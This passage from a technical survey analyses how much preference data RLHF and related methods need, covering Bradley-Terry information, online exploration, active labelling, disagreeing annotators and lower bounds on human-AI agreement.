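The slope of the Bradley-Terry curve appears in all of these bounds because it measures how much an answer reveals. Suppose one response is better than another by $g$ and wins with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. The Fisher information, which determines how accurately anyone can estimate $g$ from many answers, is

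$$I(g) = p(1-p) = \frac{1}{2+e^{g}+e^{-g}} \approx e^{-g}$$

per answer when $g$ is large. After $n$ answers, the standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{n\,I(g)}$.

| Difference in reward | How often the worse response wins | Information per answer | Answers for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 1 in 8.4 | 0.105 | 952 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
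| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.00005 | 2.2 million |

A developer can judge the size of a difference in reward only from how often the worse response wins, which almost never happens when the difference is 10.

The bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic than the table because they divide by the square of the slope $\gamma$. For rewards between $-5$ and $5$, this gives a factor of 485 million instead of 22,000. The proof of the estimation bound introduces the extra factor by treating the answers as both maximally noisy and minimally informative, but answers about very unequal responses are hardly noisy. With enough data, the mean squared error of maximum likelihood is at most about $d/(\gamma n)$, which has only one factor of $\gamma$.

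The developer can avoid even a factor of 22,000 if there are responses of intermediate quality. To measure a difference of 10, the developer can find four responses in between, each 2 better than the last, and measure the five steps separately. Even after allowing for the errors adding up, this takes about 24,000 answers instead of 2.2 million. With steps of a fixed size, the number of answers grows as the square of the total difference, rather than exponentially as it does with direct comparison.

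If the goal is only to pick the better response, a difference of 10 in reward is the easiest case, because a single answer is almost always right. The size of the difference matters when the developer has to weigh it against something else, such as the risk of a bad response or the penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Exploration that asks the wrong questions

In online RLHF, developers collect new comparisons during training, using responses written by the latest version of the model. Several online RLHF algorithms are optimistic, like RUCB for dueling bandits, meaning that they favour responses that might turn out to be very good. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that optimism can lead such algorithms to collect uninformative comparisons for an exponentially long time.

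The algorithms maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from the original model. Li and Yan report that the best values of $\beta$ for InstructGPT were about 0.01 and 0.02. Their first example has three responses, each of which the original model writes a third of the time. Response A has a reward of 1, and B and C have a reward of 0.

The VPO algorithm measures its optimism relative to a fixed mixture of responses, which in the simplest case is A alone. If the first comparison is between B and C, it gives no information about how either compares with A. The algorithm therefore assumes that at least one of them might beat A by the largest possible amount, $r_{\max}$. It trains the model to write B and C almost exclusively and then samples both responses from that model, so the next comparison is also between B and C. The answers show how B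 compares with C, but the important question is how they compare with A.

The model writes A with probability at most about $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$. Li and Yan proved that, with probability at least 16%, the algorithm loses at least 1/2 in every round after the first, for up to $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds. When $r_{\max} = 1$, that is about 11,000 rounds for $\beta = 0.1$ and more than $10^{21}$ for $\beta = 0.02$.

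The true rewards in this example differ by only 1, so a comparison with A would be quite informative. The exponential delay occurs because a small $\beta$ lets the model put almost all its probability on whichever responses have optimistic reward estimates.

Two other algorithms, XPO and SELM, avoid that problem by always drawing one of the two responses from the original model. This can also fail if the original model usually produces terrible responses. In the second example, it nearly always produces a response with reward 0, while the two good responses have rewards of $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$. Both good responses win nearly every comparison with the terrible one, so the comparisons don't show which good response is better. This is the problem in the last row of the table.

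Suppose the original model writes each good response with probability 1 in 10,000 and $r_{\max}$ is 10. Sampling in this way then has at least a 1/64 chance of losing at least 0.01 per round for 10,000 rounds. These figures are much weaker than those for VPO, and the delay is exponential only if the good responses are also exponentially rare at the start.

Li and Yan propose drawing one response from the latest version of the model and the other from the version before it. As the model improves, so does the response that it has to beat, and the comparisons stay informative. They proved that the regret over $T$ rounds grows as

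$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

with factors that are polynomial in $r_{\max}$ and the number of responses $A$. The bound also depends on how well the original model agrees with people's preferences. For small $\beta$ the exponent is close to 1/2, and it rises to 2/3 when $\beta = 1$. Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate of this kind is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factor.

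Their result covers only a single prompt with a list of separate responses, so the dependence on the number of outcomes returns. When $\beta = 0$, the regret includes a term on the order of $A^2 r_{\max}\sqrt T$, where $A$ is the number of responses and $T$ is the number of rounds. With 1,000 responses, reducing this term to a tenth of $r_{\max}$ per round takes about $10^{14}$ rounds, ignoring constants. The proof does not yet apply to models that learn about one response from comparisons between others.

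### Error rates that depend on the data

The bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ covers the hardest case, in which the best response leads by an amount that shrinks as the dataset grows. For a fixed set of prompts and responses, the gaps are fixed too. Once the estimation errors are smaller than the gaps, the developer picks the right response for every prompt, and the only remaining risk is an unusually large error. Chen and Tan proved that the expected loss then falls exponentially, as

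$$e^{-n/(C H)}, \qquad H = \max_{\text{prompt},\,i}\ \frac{\gamma_i}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

The maximum is over prompts and suboptimal responses $i$. Here $\Delta_i$ is how far response $i$ falls short of the best one, and $\gamma_i$ (unrelated to the slope $\gamma$) measures how indirect the comparison between the two is in the data.

Chen and Tan find $\gamma_i$ by writing the difference in features between the two responses as a weighted sum of the feature differences for the pairs that people compared. If $w_j$ is the weight on pair $j$ and $N_j$ is that pair's share of the data, then $\gamma_i = \sum_j w_j^2/N_j$, using the weights that minimize this sum. If every comparison is between curry and salad, $\gamma_i$ is 1 for that pair. If half the comparisons are between curry and soup and the other half between soup and salad, both weights are 1 and $\gamma_i$ is 4, so the developer needs four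 times as much data to compare curry with salad.

Their algorithm converts the win rate of each compared pair into log-odds, which estimate the difference in reward, and combines them using the same weights. Once the dataset is large, doubling it roughly squares the expected loss. If a dataset brings the loss to 0.01, one twice the size brings it to about 0.0001, whereas under the worst-case bound it would fall by only 29%.

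Chen and Tan also proved a matching lower bound. For each problem in a wide class, there is another, at most eight times as hard, such that no method's loss can fall faster than $e^{-n/(C'H)}$ on both. The two bounds have different constants, $C$ and $C'$, which depend on the range of rewards. When rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the proof of the lower bound determines the amount of evidence in the data only to within a factor of $e^{6R}$. This factor is about 400 when $R = 1$ and $10^{13}$ when $R = 5$, so the match is not very informative when rewards vary widely.

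Coverage is strictly required here. If the difference between two responses is not a weighted sum of the differences that people compared, another reward function fits the data equally well but favours a different response. Chen and Tan proved that no method can have a vanishing loss under both reward functions.

Protecting annotators' privacy has little effect on accuracy when there is a lot of data. Chen and Tan add random noise to the win rates so that nobody can infer an individual answer from the algorithm's output. The noise shrinks as $1/n$, while the sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, so the exponent stays on the same order for large datasets.

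### Which pairs to label

A developer with a large pool of unlabelled pairs can choose which ones to send to annotators. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, asked how many labels it takes to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool. Earlier methods mostly tried to reduce the overall uncertainty about the weights, or the uncertainty about whichever pair was most uncertain. Zhao and Jun point out that this can waste labels. For example, a confidence interval of 1 to 4 for the difference in reward is wide, but it is entirely above zero, so the developer already knows which response is better. An interval of $-0.4$ to $0.6$ is narrower but includes zero, so either response could be better.

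Their design therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its difference in reward. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair, and let $\lambda_z$ be the share of labels that goes to that pair. The number of labels needed is on the order of $\log(1/\delta)$ times

$$\rho = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\ \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(\theta\cdot z)^2}, \qquad H(\lambda) = \sum_{z}\lambda_z\, I(\theta\cdot z)\, z z^\top,$$

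where $I$ is the information per answer from the table. The developer doesn't know $\theta$ in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from the labels collected so far and adjusts its choices.

For example, a pool might contain 100 pairs, each depending on a different feature, with a reward difference of 2 in 99 pairs and 0.1 in the last. If every pair gets the same number of labels, $\rho$ is effectively about 40,100, because every other pair must get as many labels as the last one needs. The best division gives about 63% of the labels to the last pair and lowers $\rho$ to about 640, a 63-fold reduction.

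Zhao and Jun proved that the leading term of their bound is optimal up to a constant that depends on the largest difference in reward, so a wide range of rewards weakens this result too. They also designed a simpler algorithm that picks pairs greedily. They report that in experiments on real preference datasets and synthetic data, their algorithms consistently improved on earlier methods, producing reward models that were more accurate and better at picking the best of several responses.

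Predicting every pair correctly is a demanding goal, like recovering a full ranking. In the example, most of the labels go to a pair where a mistake would lose only 0.1. Zhao and Jun defend the goal by arguing that a reward model has to do more than identify the best response. A model that correctly prefers the best of three responses may still rank the other two in the wrong order.

### Scores instead of comparisons

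If an annotator scored each response, a developer could work out her comparisons from the scores, so scores contain at least as much information as comparisons. How many fewer queries the developer needs with scores depends on what the developer wants to learn.

Suppose first that she never makes a mistake and scores every response on one consistent scale. Ranking $K$ responses then takes $K$ scores or, by the sorting bound, at least on the order of $K\log K$ comparisons. For nine responses, that is 9 scores or at least 19 comparisons. The developer can get close to the sorting bound only by choosing comparisons adaptively. He can't determine the ranking without comparing every pair of neighbours in it, and a random half of the 36 pairs, chosen in advance, includes them all only about once in 700 tries. Scoring reduces the number of questions by a factor on the order of $K$ relative to comparisons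 chosen in advance, but only by a factor of $\log K$ relative to adaptive ones. If he only wants the best of the nine responses, scoring saves nothing, because 8 comparisons are enough.

With noisy answers, Shah and colleagues found that scores and comparisons have the same rate of error when the range of utilities is fixed. When that range is wide, scores could need far fewer answers than comparisons. Suppose each score is off by about 1 unit of reward, with independent errors. Then 200 scores for each of two responses, or 400 in total, determine the difference between them with a standard error of 0.1, regardless of its size. To reach the same standard error, comparisons also take 400 answers when the responses are equally good, but 2.2 million when they differ by 10 units.

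Asking people to rank several responses at once is a compromise between the two. A ranking of nine responses contains up to 18.5 bits. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into all its pairs and treated these as separate comparisons, although they are not independent. Zhu and colleagues proved that this still leads to the right weights, but that fitting the rankings directly is more accurate with large samples. In their simulations, the advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

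Wang and colleagues showed that, under the standard model of rankings, one ranking of $K$ responses can supply about $K/2$ independent comparisons. Under this model, a developer could put several copies of the same two responses in one list and get a separate answer from each pair of copies. Wang and colleagues doubt that people behave this way, since someone who sees the same two responses again will probably rank them in the same order.

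The case for scores rests on an equally strong assumption, that an annotator's errors are independent and the same size across a range of 10. This would require a scale that covers the whole range and an annotator who uses it the same way from one day to the next. An annotator who rates responses from 1 to 5 has to give the same top mark to everything above a certain quality, so her scores can't measure large differences either.

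## People who disagree: how many answers each person must give, 2025 and 2026

The bounds on reward learning assume that all annotators share one reward function. Under that assumption, one answer from each of a thousand people is as useful as a thousand independent answers from one person. But when people's preferences differ, a developer who collects only one answer per person may never learn which option people like best on average.

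### When the majority and the average differ

Suppose every diner has a utility between 0 and 1 for each dish and picks curry over soup with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(u_{\text{curry}}-u_{\text{soup}})}} .$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a steepness $s$, which is the same for everyone and determines how reliably people pick the dish they prefer. Suppose $s = 5$ and 60% of diners prefer curry by 0.4 in utility, so each of them picks it 88% of the time. The other 40% prefer soup by 0.7 and pick curry only 3% of the time. Curry wins 54% of all comparisons, but soup has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04.

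The majority and the average differ because the win rate curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 0.7 is nearly twice as strong as one of 0.4, but it moves the win rate only 47 points from 50%, while the weaker one moves it 38.

Asking more diners doesn't help if each answers only once. In another town, everyone prefers curry by 0.032, and curry also wins 54% of comparisons. The answers in both towns are then independent, with the same 54% chance of favoring curry, so a waiter who asks a million diners will know that percentage very precisely but can't tell which town he is in. If each diner answers twice, with independent errors, he can tell quickly, because about 15% of diners contradict themselves in the first town and about 50% in the second.

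Under this model, a diner who picks soup 97% of the time counts as preferring it by 0.7, whether she cares a lot or just finds the choice easy.

### How much utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad the resulting choices can be. They measure distortion, as in elections, by dividing the best option's average utility by that of the option chosen. If each person gives one answer and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

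$$D = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 when $s = 1$, 2.5 when $s = 5$ and 5.0 when $s = 10$.

In the hard case, a few diners love one dish and everyone else is nearly indifferent. Suppose $s = 5$, about 2.5% of diners value curry at 1 and every other dish at 0, and the rest value curry at 0 and every other dish at 0.01. Diners' choices then split 50-50 between any two dishes, so the waiter can only guess. On a long menu he will almost certainly miss curry, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other dish.

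With two or more answers per person, a method could detect that a few diners always pick curry. But a small change to the example makes curry narrowly lose every pairwise vote while keeping nearly the same advantage in average utility. Gölz and colleagues proved that the bound still holds for any method that gives an option that loses every pairwise vote no more than an equal share of the probability. Most respected voting rules meet this condition. To do better, a developer would have to be willing to choose an option that loses to every alternative by majority vote.

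The bound doesn't grow with the number of options, unlike the distortion of voting rules that use only reliable rankings, because noisy answers contain some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. When $s = 5$, a difference in utility of $t$ moves a person's win probability away from 1/2 by between $0.49t$ and $1.25t$. Since utilities are never negative, an option that wins at least half of its comparisons with the best option must have at least 0.49/1.25, or 39%, of the best option's average utility, so the distortion is at most about 2.5.

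Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses this. It trains a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other allowed model. If every model is allowed, NLHF produces the von Neumann winner from the dueling bandit literature, while RLHF produces the Borda winner. In practice, developers using either method keep the trained model close to the original, which greatly changes the bounds.

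| Method | Distortion if any option is allowed | Distortion if the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one answer per person | At least $D$ | At least $D$ |
| NLHF | $D$ | $D$ |
| RLHF | At least about $s$ for large $s$, and at most $D^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $s$ |

RLHF can fail this badly when nearly all the comparisons include an option that will rarely be available. Suppose 97.5% of diners value curry at 1, soup at 0.2 and salad at 0, while the other 2.5% value salad at 1 and the rest at 0. When $s = 5$, salad beats curry 3.1% of the time and soup beats it 3.0% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons include curry, maximum likelihood gives salad a higher reward than soup, even though soup wins most of the few direct comparisons between them. This does no harm while curry is available. But if the restaurant can hardly ever serve curry, it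 will serve salad, with an average utility of 0.025, when soup would have given 0.195, nearly 8 times as much. When $s = 10$, a similar example gives a factor of more than 600.

The example requires the compared responses to look very different from what the original model writes. If the pairs come from the original model, Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion can be at least about $s$, and they leave open whether it can be exponential. But if the choice of the first response in a pair affects the choice of the second, the distortion of RLHF can be unlimited for a fixed $s$. They see this as a risk for Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), a website where people compare two language models' answers to their own prompts. Its leaderboard fits a single Bradley-Terry model to the votes, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

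### Symmetric disagreement

One answer per person is enough to find the right order if people's disagreements are balanced. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes a dish more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The flattening of the curve then affects both sides equally, and the option with the higher average utility wins more than half of its comparisons. The diners in the first town don't fit this assumption, because their average preference is 0.04 in favour of soup, but 60% of them are 0.44 away from it on one side and 40% are 0.66 away on the other.

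Even under symmetry, the standard RLHF fit can get the order wrong. Aouad and colleagues show that when utilities are weighted sums of features and the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, the fit's estimate is proportional to an average of people's weights. Each person counts in this average according to the variance of her answers, $p(1-p)$, averaged over the questions. People who answer almost at random therefore count the most, and people with very strong preferences hardly count. For the question about curry and soup, the variance is 0.105 for a diner who prefers curry and 0.028 for one who prefers soup.

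The sign estimator looks for the utility function whose ranking agrees with as many answers as possible. It uses only which option wins a majority, not the size of that majority. When utilities are weighted sums, its error in estimating the direction of the average weights shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$ in the number of answers $n$, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers. In a test on simulated personas calibrated to real users, which did not enforce symmetry, it reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41° and the share of pairs put in the wrong order from 12% to 8%.

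### Asking the same person again

Without symmetry, the developer needs repeated answers. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) consider a developer who wants to rank language models by their average utility across people and tasks. The developer samples many contexts, each consisting of one person and one task, picks two models for each context and asks that person to compare them $d$ times. Utilities can take any value between 0 and 1, the steepness is known, and repeated answers are independent. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. Aiyer and Shao ask how large $d$ must be when the number of contexts is unlimited.

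The obvious method estimates each person's difference in utility by maximum likelihood, limits the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages over people. The resulting average is biased. If someone's true difference is 1, chance can make her estimate too low but never too high, and the typical error after $d$ answers is on the order of $1/\sqrt d$. Averaging over more people doesn't remove this bias, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. To make the bias smaller than the gap $\Delta$, the developer needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ answers from each person in the worst case.

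Removing the limit creates a different problem. If option A wins $W$ of the $d$ comparisons, the unrestricted estimate of its advantage is

$$\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{W}{d-W},$$

which is infinite whenever one option wins every time. Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithm with a difference of harmonic numbers,

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(H_W - H_{d-W}\right), \qquad H_k = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k, \quad H_0 = 0 .$$

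If A wins three of four comparisons, the logarithm is 1.10 and the harmonic version is 0.83. If it wins all four, the logarithm is infinite and the harmonic version is 2.08.

The harmonic numbers work because of what they average out to. If A wins each comparison with probability $p$, the expected value of the harmonic version, before dividing by $s$, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k} .$$

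With infinitely many terms, this sum equals $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is $s$ times the true difference. The bias therefore comes only from the missing terms after the $d$th, which shrink exponentially as $d$ grows, so the developer needs on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ answers per context. A third method keeps the limited estimates but replaces each with a corrected value from a table. The table's values are chosen to make the bias small for every possible true difference, and the method needs the same order of answers per context.

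For the diners who disagree about curry and soup, curry actually trails soup by 0.04, but the harmonic version gives it an expected lead of 0.016 when each diner answers once. At first the error grows with more answers, and the expected lead rises to 0.027 with four each. It falls to 0.015 with ten. From 17 answers each onward, the expected estimate correctly puts curry behind, and with 50 the gap is 0.032.

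### Why a logarithm is the best possible

Asking each person the same question a few times may not be enough to tell two populations apart. If A wins with probability $p$ for a given person, the probability of any particular sequence of $d$ answers with $w$ wins is $p^w(1-p)^{d-w}$, a polynomial in $p$ of degree $d$. The distribution of the developer's data therefore depends only on the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$ over the population, and two populations with the same $d$ averages produce the same distribution. The two towns are an example for $d = 1$, since the average of $p$ is 54% in both.

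Utility depends on $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is not a polynomial, so two such populations can still differ in average utility. Aiyer and Shao construct pairs in which A is better in one population and B in the other, with a gap equal to the error of the best polynomial approximation of degree $d$. That error falls exponentially with $d$, but not faster, so every method needs at least on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats.

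These results treat the steepness as fixed, and the constants depend heavily on it. For a gap of 0.04, the bound on the harmonic version's bias guarantees success with 14 answers per context when $s = 1$, but only with about 480 when $s = 5$. The lower bound for $s = 5$ is only three, so the number needed could be far below 480. Steep curves cause the same trouble as large differences in reward, because people almost never pick the option they like less.

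### A random number of questions

The developer can ask different people different numbers of questions. In the infinite sum, $p^k$ is the probability that A wins the first $k$ comparisons, so checking whether A wins all $k$ gives an unbiased estimate of that term. Aiyer and Shao draw a random number of questions for each context, usually a small one, and give later terms more weight because they are sampled less often. They named the method after Russian roulette, a term for this kind of random stopping in simulation. The maximum number of repeats is still on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$, but the average per context stays constant as the gap shrinks.

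Another version, for developers who don't know the gap in advance, has no maximum number of questions. The average must be above $1 + e^s$, which is 3.7 when $s = 1$ and 149 when $s = 5$.

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on five invented options with $s = 1$. In the hardest setting, about a third of the contexts favour one option by 1 and the rest favour a close rival by 0.49. The table shows the smallest number of answers per context they tried that would give the right ranking with enough contexts.

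| Smallest gap | Limited estimates | Harmonic correction | Random number of questions, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.84 |
| 0.01 | 1,024 | 8 | 2.14 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.14 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.24 |

The jump between the first two rows occurs because the better option wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with its rival when the gap is 0.02, but slightly less than half when the gap is 0.015. The method with the lookup table needed 12 to 16 answers throughout.

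For a more realistic test, Aiyer and Shao grouped prompts from 140,000 LM Arena comparisons into 30 clusters. They fitted scores for five language models in each cluster and rescaled the scores so that neighbouring models were 0.005 apart on average. With the clusters weighted as in the real data, one answer per context was enough even for the limited estimates. Those estimates failed only after the weights were shifted at least 90% of the way towards a mix chosen to mislead them. The estimates then needed 96 answers per context, while the harmonic correction needed four. The failure can therefore occur with realistic differences between models, but this experiment gives no evidence that it is common.

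Even with enough answers per context, finding the right ranking takes a lot of data. In the misleading mix, with 32 answers per context, the harmonic correction found the right ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 contexts and in 99.95% with a million contexts, or 32 million answers. The limited estimates were right in 2.8% of simulations with 100,000 contexts and in none with a million, because adding people only made the wrong ranking more likely.

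### One answer is enough if utilities are linear

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gives much more hopeful results. One comparison per voter is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, and two are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. Both results assume that utility is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, that every voter's weight vector has length 1, and that the questioner can find two options that differ in any chosen direction.

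Suppose the waiter picks a random direction, such as "much spicier and a little less sweet", and offers a diner two dishes that differ in that way. If she prefers the first, he writes down the direction as a vector; otherwise he writes down zero. She approves of the half of all directions closest to her weights, so over many questions his notes average out to a vector in the same direction as her weights. Its length is a known constant, $1/\pi$ with two features. Because averaging is linear, he can put each question to a different diner and divide the average of his notes by the constant to get the population's average weights, which determine the average utility of any dish. To get within $\epsilon$ of the average weights, he needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ diners.

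This would work even for the diners who disagree about curry and soup. Suppose the two dishes differ by one unit of spice, and sweetness is the only other feature. The squares of each diner's weights add up to 1. A diner who prefers curry by 0.4 has a weight of 0.4 on spice, so her weight on sweetness must be about 0.92 in size. A diner who prefers soup by 0.7 has a weight on sweetness of only about 0.71 in size. The waiter can therefore learn from questions about sweetness that the first diner only slightly prefers curry, without asking her about curry twice.

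### What one answer leaves out

One answer per voter doesn't reveal how much people disagree. Suppose half the diners in one population love spice, the other half hate it just as much, and nobody cares about sweetness. In a second population, spice and sweetness are swapped. Every question splits both populations 50-50. A very spicy dish has an average utility of zero in both, but it divides the first population and leaves the second indifferent.

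Asking each diner a second question distinguishes the two populations. The waiter first asks whether she would like a dish to be both spicier and sweeter, then whether she would like it spicier but less sweet. Everyone in the first population gives the same answer to both questions, while everyone in the second says yes to one and no to the other.

Ge and colleagues proved that two answers per voter reveal the rest of the distribution. Single answers show only its asymmetry, because two equal groups with opposite weights cancel out. Products of two answers from the same voter don't cancel, so they supply the symmetric part. A developer with two answers per voter could avoid divisive options by scoring each option as its average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation across people. Estimating that standard deviation takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ voters, up to a logarithmic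 factor, where $\epsilon$ is the error in the averages used to compute it.

Estimating finer details than the spread can take far more voters. With 10 features, the upper bound for estimating the average of all products of four weights is on the order of $10^{15}$ voters if each answers twice and about 600,000 if each answers four times, before dividing by $\epsilon^2$ and ignoring logarithms. Two answers per person are therefore enough in principle, but a developer who wants more than the spread should ask each person more questions.

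One graded answer per voter, reporting whether she prefers the first option by at least a fixed amount, can replace two plain answers. For almost every choice of that amount, these answers identify the full distribution. Ge and colleagues don't yet have a bound on how many voters this takes.

### Why the results differ

The impossibility for single answers and the theorem that one answer is enough are both correct, because they make different assumptions.

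| | Aiyer and Shao | Aouad and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything spread symmetrically around the average | Weighted sum of known features |
| Strength of preference | Differs between people | Differs between people | Weights have length 1 for everyone |
| Noise | Bradley-Terry, known steepness, independent repeats | Bradley-Terry | None, or any known symmetric curve |
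| Questions | The same pair again for the same person and task | Pairs drawn from a fixed distribution | Any direction in feature space |
| Answers per person to find the best average | Order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ | 1 | 1 |

With arbitrary utilities, we can learn how strongly a person prefers curry to soup only from how often she contradicts herself when asked about that pair repeatedly. With linear utilities and a weight vector of length 1, her answer to any question is informative about every pair, and everyone's preferences are equally strong overall.

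Being able to choose the questions helps even if some people feel more strongly than others. Suppose utilities are linear and the restaurant can make two dishes that differ in the same way as curry and soup, but only a tenth as much. The diners' preferences shrink to 0.04 and 0.07, where the curve is almost straight, and the dish closer to curry wins 49.5% of comparisons, compared with 54% for curry against soup. One answer per diner is then enough to rank the dishes correctly, but the margin is so small that the better dish needs about 30,000 diners to have a 95% chance of winning a majority.

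The two lines of work also define the average differently. In Aiyer and Shao's model, people who answer more consistently have more influence on the result. Fixing the length of everyone's weights instead gives each person the same total influence, similar to how election theorists make each voter's utilities add up to 1. The best option for a population could differ between the two standards, and no amount of data would settle which standard to use.

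### What real annotation data look like

Real data rarely include repeated answers to the same question. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or about 2.7 votes each. Users write their own prompts and the website picks the models, so even a user with several votes has probably never judged the same two answers twice. A user who did might well remember her first choice. Gölz and colleagues allow for this by letting one person's answers be perfectly correlated, in which case 17 answers about curry and soup give no more information than one. The assumption that repeated answers are independent is therefore the hardest to meet, and the $\log(1/\Delta)$ result depends on it more than on any other.

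Ge and colleagues need only two answers from each person to estimate the spread, and two answers to different questions are much easier to get. But the data must show that both answers came from the same person, and Ge and colleagues point out that developers typically collect preference data without keeping annotator identifiers. An anonymous code for each annotator would be enough to link the answers.

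Their other assumptions are only partly realistic. Much of the theory already treats reward as a weighted sum of a language model's features, so assuming linearity adds little, although nobody knows whether each individual's preferences fit it. The assumption that everyone's weights have equal length is a convention for comparing people, and comparisons without noise can't test it. The assumption that a developer can ask about any direction is hard to meet in practice, because a developer can sample responses from a model but can't easily produce a pair that differs in exactly one chosen way. Ge and colleagues describe this as an engineering problem of generating the right responses.

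If the identifiers are already gone, a developer can still aim for a weaker goal. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same win rates, so they don't try to recover the true mixture. They train several weighted reward functions so that if 70% of annotators prefer one response, functions with about 70% of the total weight score it higher. On the order of $1/\epsilon$ reward functions are enough to reduce the mean squared error in these shares to $\epsilon$. Finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general, unless P = NP, but their practical training method matched annotators' shares more closely than any single reward function could.

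Such a set of reward functions preserves minority views, but it can't separate disagreement from noise. In the first town, 60% of the diners prefer curry, but 54% of the functions would give curry the higher reward. The set also wouldn't show that the soup lovers feel more strongly.

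## Alignment as an agreement problem: lower bounds of 2025 and 2026

In the problems so far, a questioner had to get information from people. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, instead treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they expect roughly the same things, and asks how many bits this takes. He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, even for honest, perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. His bounds rest on very different assumptions, and some bounds are much more general than others.

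### From Aumann to Aaronson

The idea comes from a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose Alice and Bob start with the same beliefs, called a common prior, and then learn different things. If each knows the other's current estimate of some quantity, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal. Aumann's theorem doesn't cover how long they would have to talk to reach that point.

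*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) bounds how many messages two people need to reach agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their estimates of a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of guests who will like a new dish. They agree to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after on the order of $1/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ messages. Agreeing to within 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 2,000 messages, ignoring constants. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible states of the world.

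This is because the estimates can't keep changing by large amounts. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob's new estimate is hers plus an adjustment for what he knows and she doesn't. Because they share a prior, the adjustment averages to zero given her estimate, so the mean square of the estimates rises by the mean square of the adjustment. If Bob's new estimate differs from Alice's by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, that rise is at least $\delta\epsilon^2$. The mean square of the estimates can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most $1/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ times.

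Aaronson's lower bound is far smaller. Alice and Bob each hold a whole number between 1 and $2^n$, and both estimate the sum of the two numbers divided by $2^{n+1}$. Alice knows her own number exactly, so Bob's estimate can match hers only if he learns that number to within a fraction of about $\epsilon$ of its range. Each therefore has to send on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ bits. Aaronson could not prove a better bound, but he conjectured that the number of bits may have to grow with $n$ if Alice and Bob must agree in every case.

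### Many agents, many objectives and no common prior

Nayebi does not assume a common prior, which is a strong assumption for two people and a stronger one for a person and an AI system. His framework has $N$ agents, including at least one person and one AI system, and $M$ objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective has a set of $D$ possible states and a function that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. In a language model pipeline, a state might be a prompt together with the model's reply and a record of the tools it used.

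Each agent has its own prior over the states and private information that rules out some of them. The agents broadcast messages, and each agent discards the states that don't fit what it has heard. They succeed when, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In RLHF, the messages would be comparisons, ratings and safety flags.

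Learning a diner's preferences is a special case. The state includes her tastes, and each objective is her utility for one dish. She knows these utilities and the AI system doesn't, so she has to convey all $M$ of them to within $\epsilon$.

The goal is agreement, not accuracy. Two agents who know nothing and share a mistaken prior agree before anyone has said a word.

The table gives Nayebi's main results up to constant factors. The prior distance $\nu$ is zero if all agents have the same prior and grows as their priors differ more.

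| Who communicates, and how | Cost | What the result requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited agents, any protocol | At least $MN^2\log(1/\epsilon)$ bits | The hardest objectives and priors |
| Unlimited agents, smooth protocol | At least $MN^2(\nu + \log(1/\epsilon))$ bits | Beliefs that end up no further apart than the priors were |
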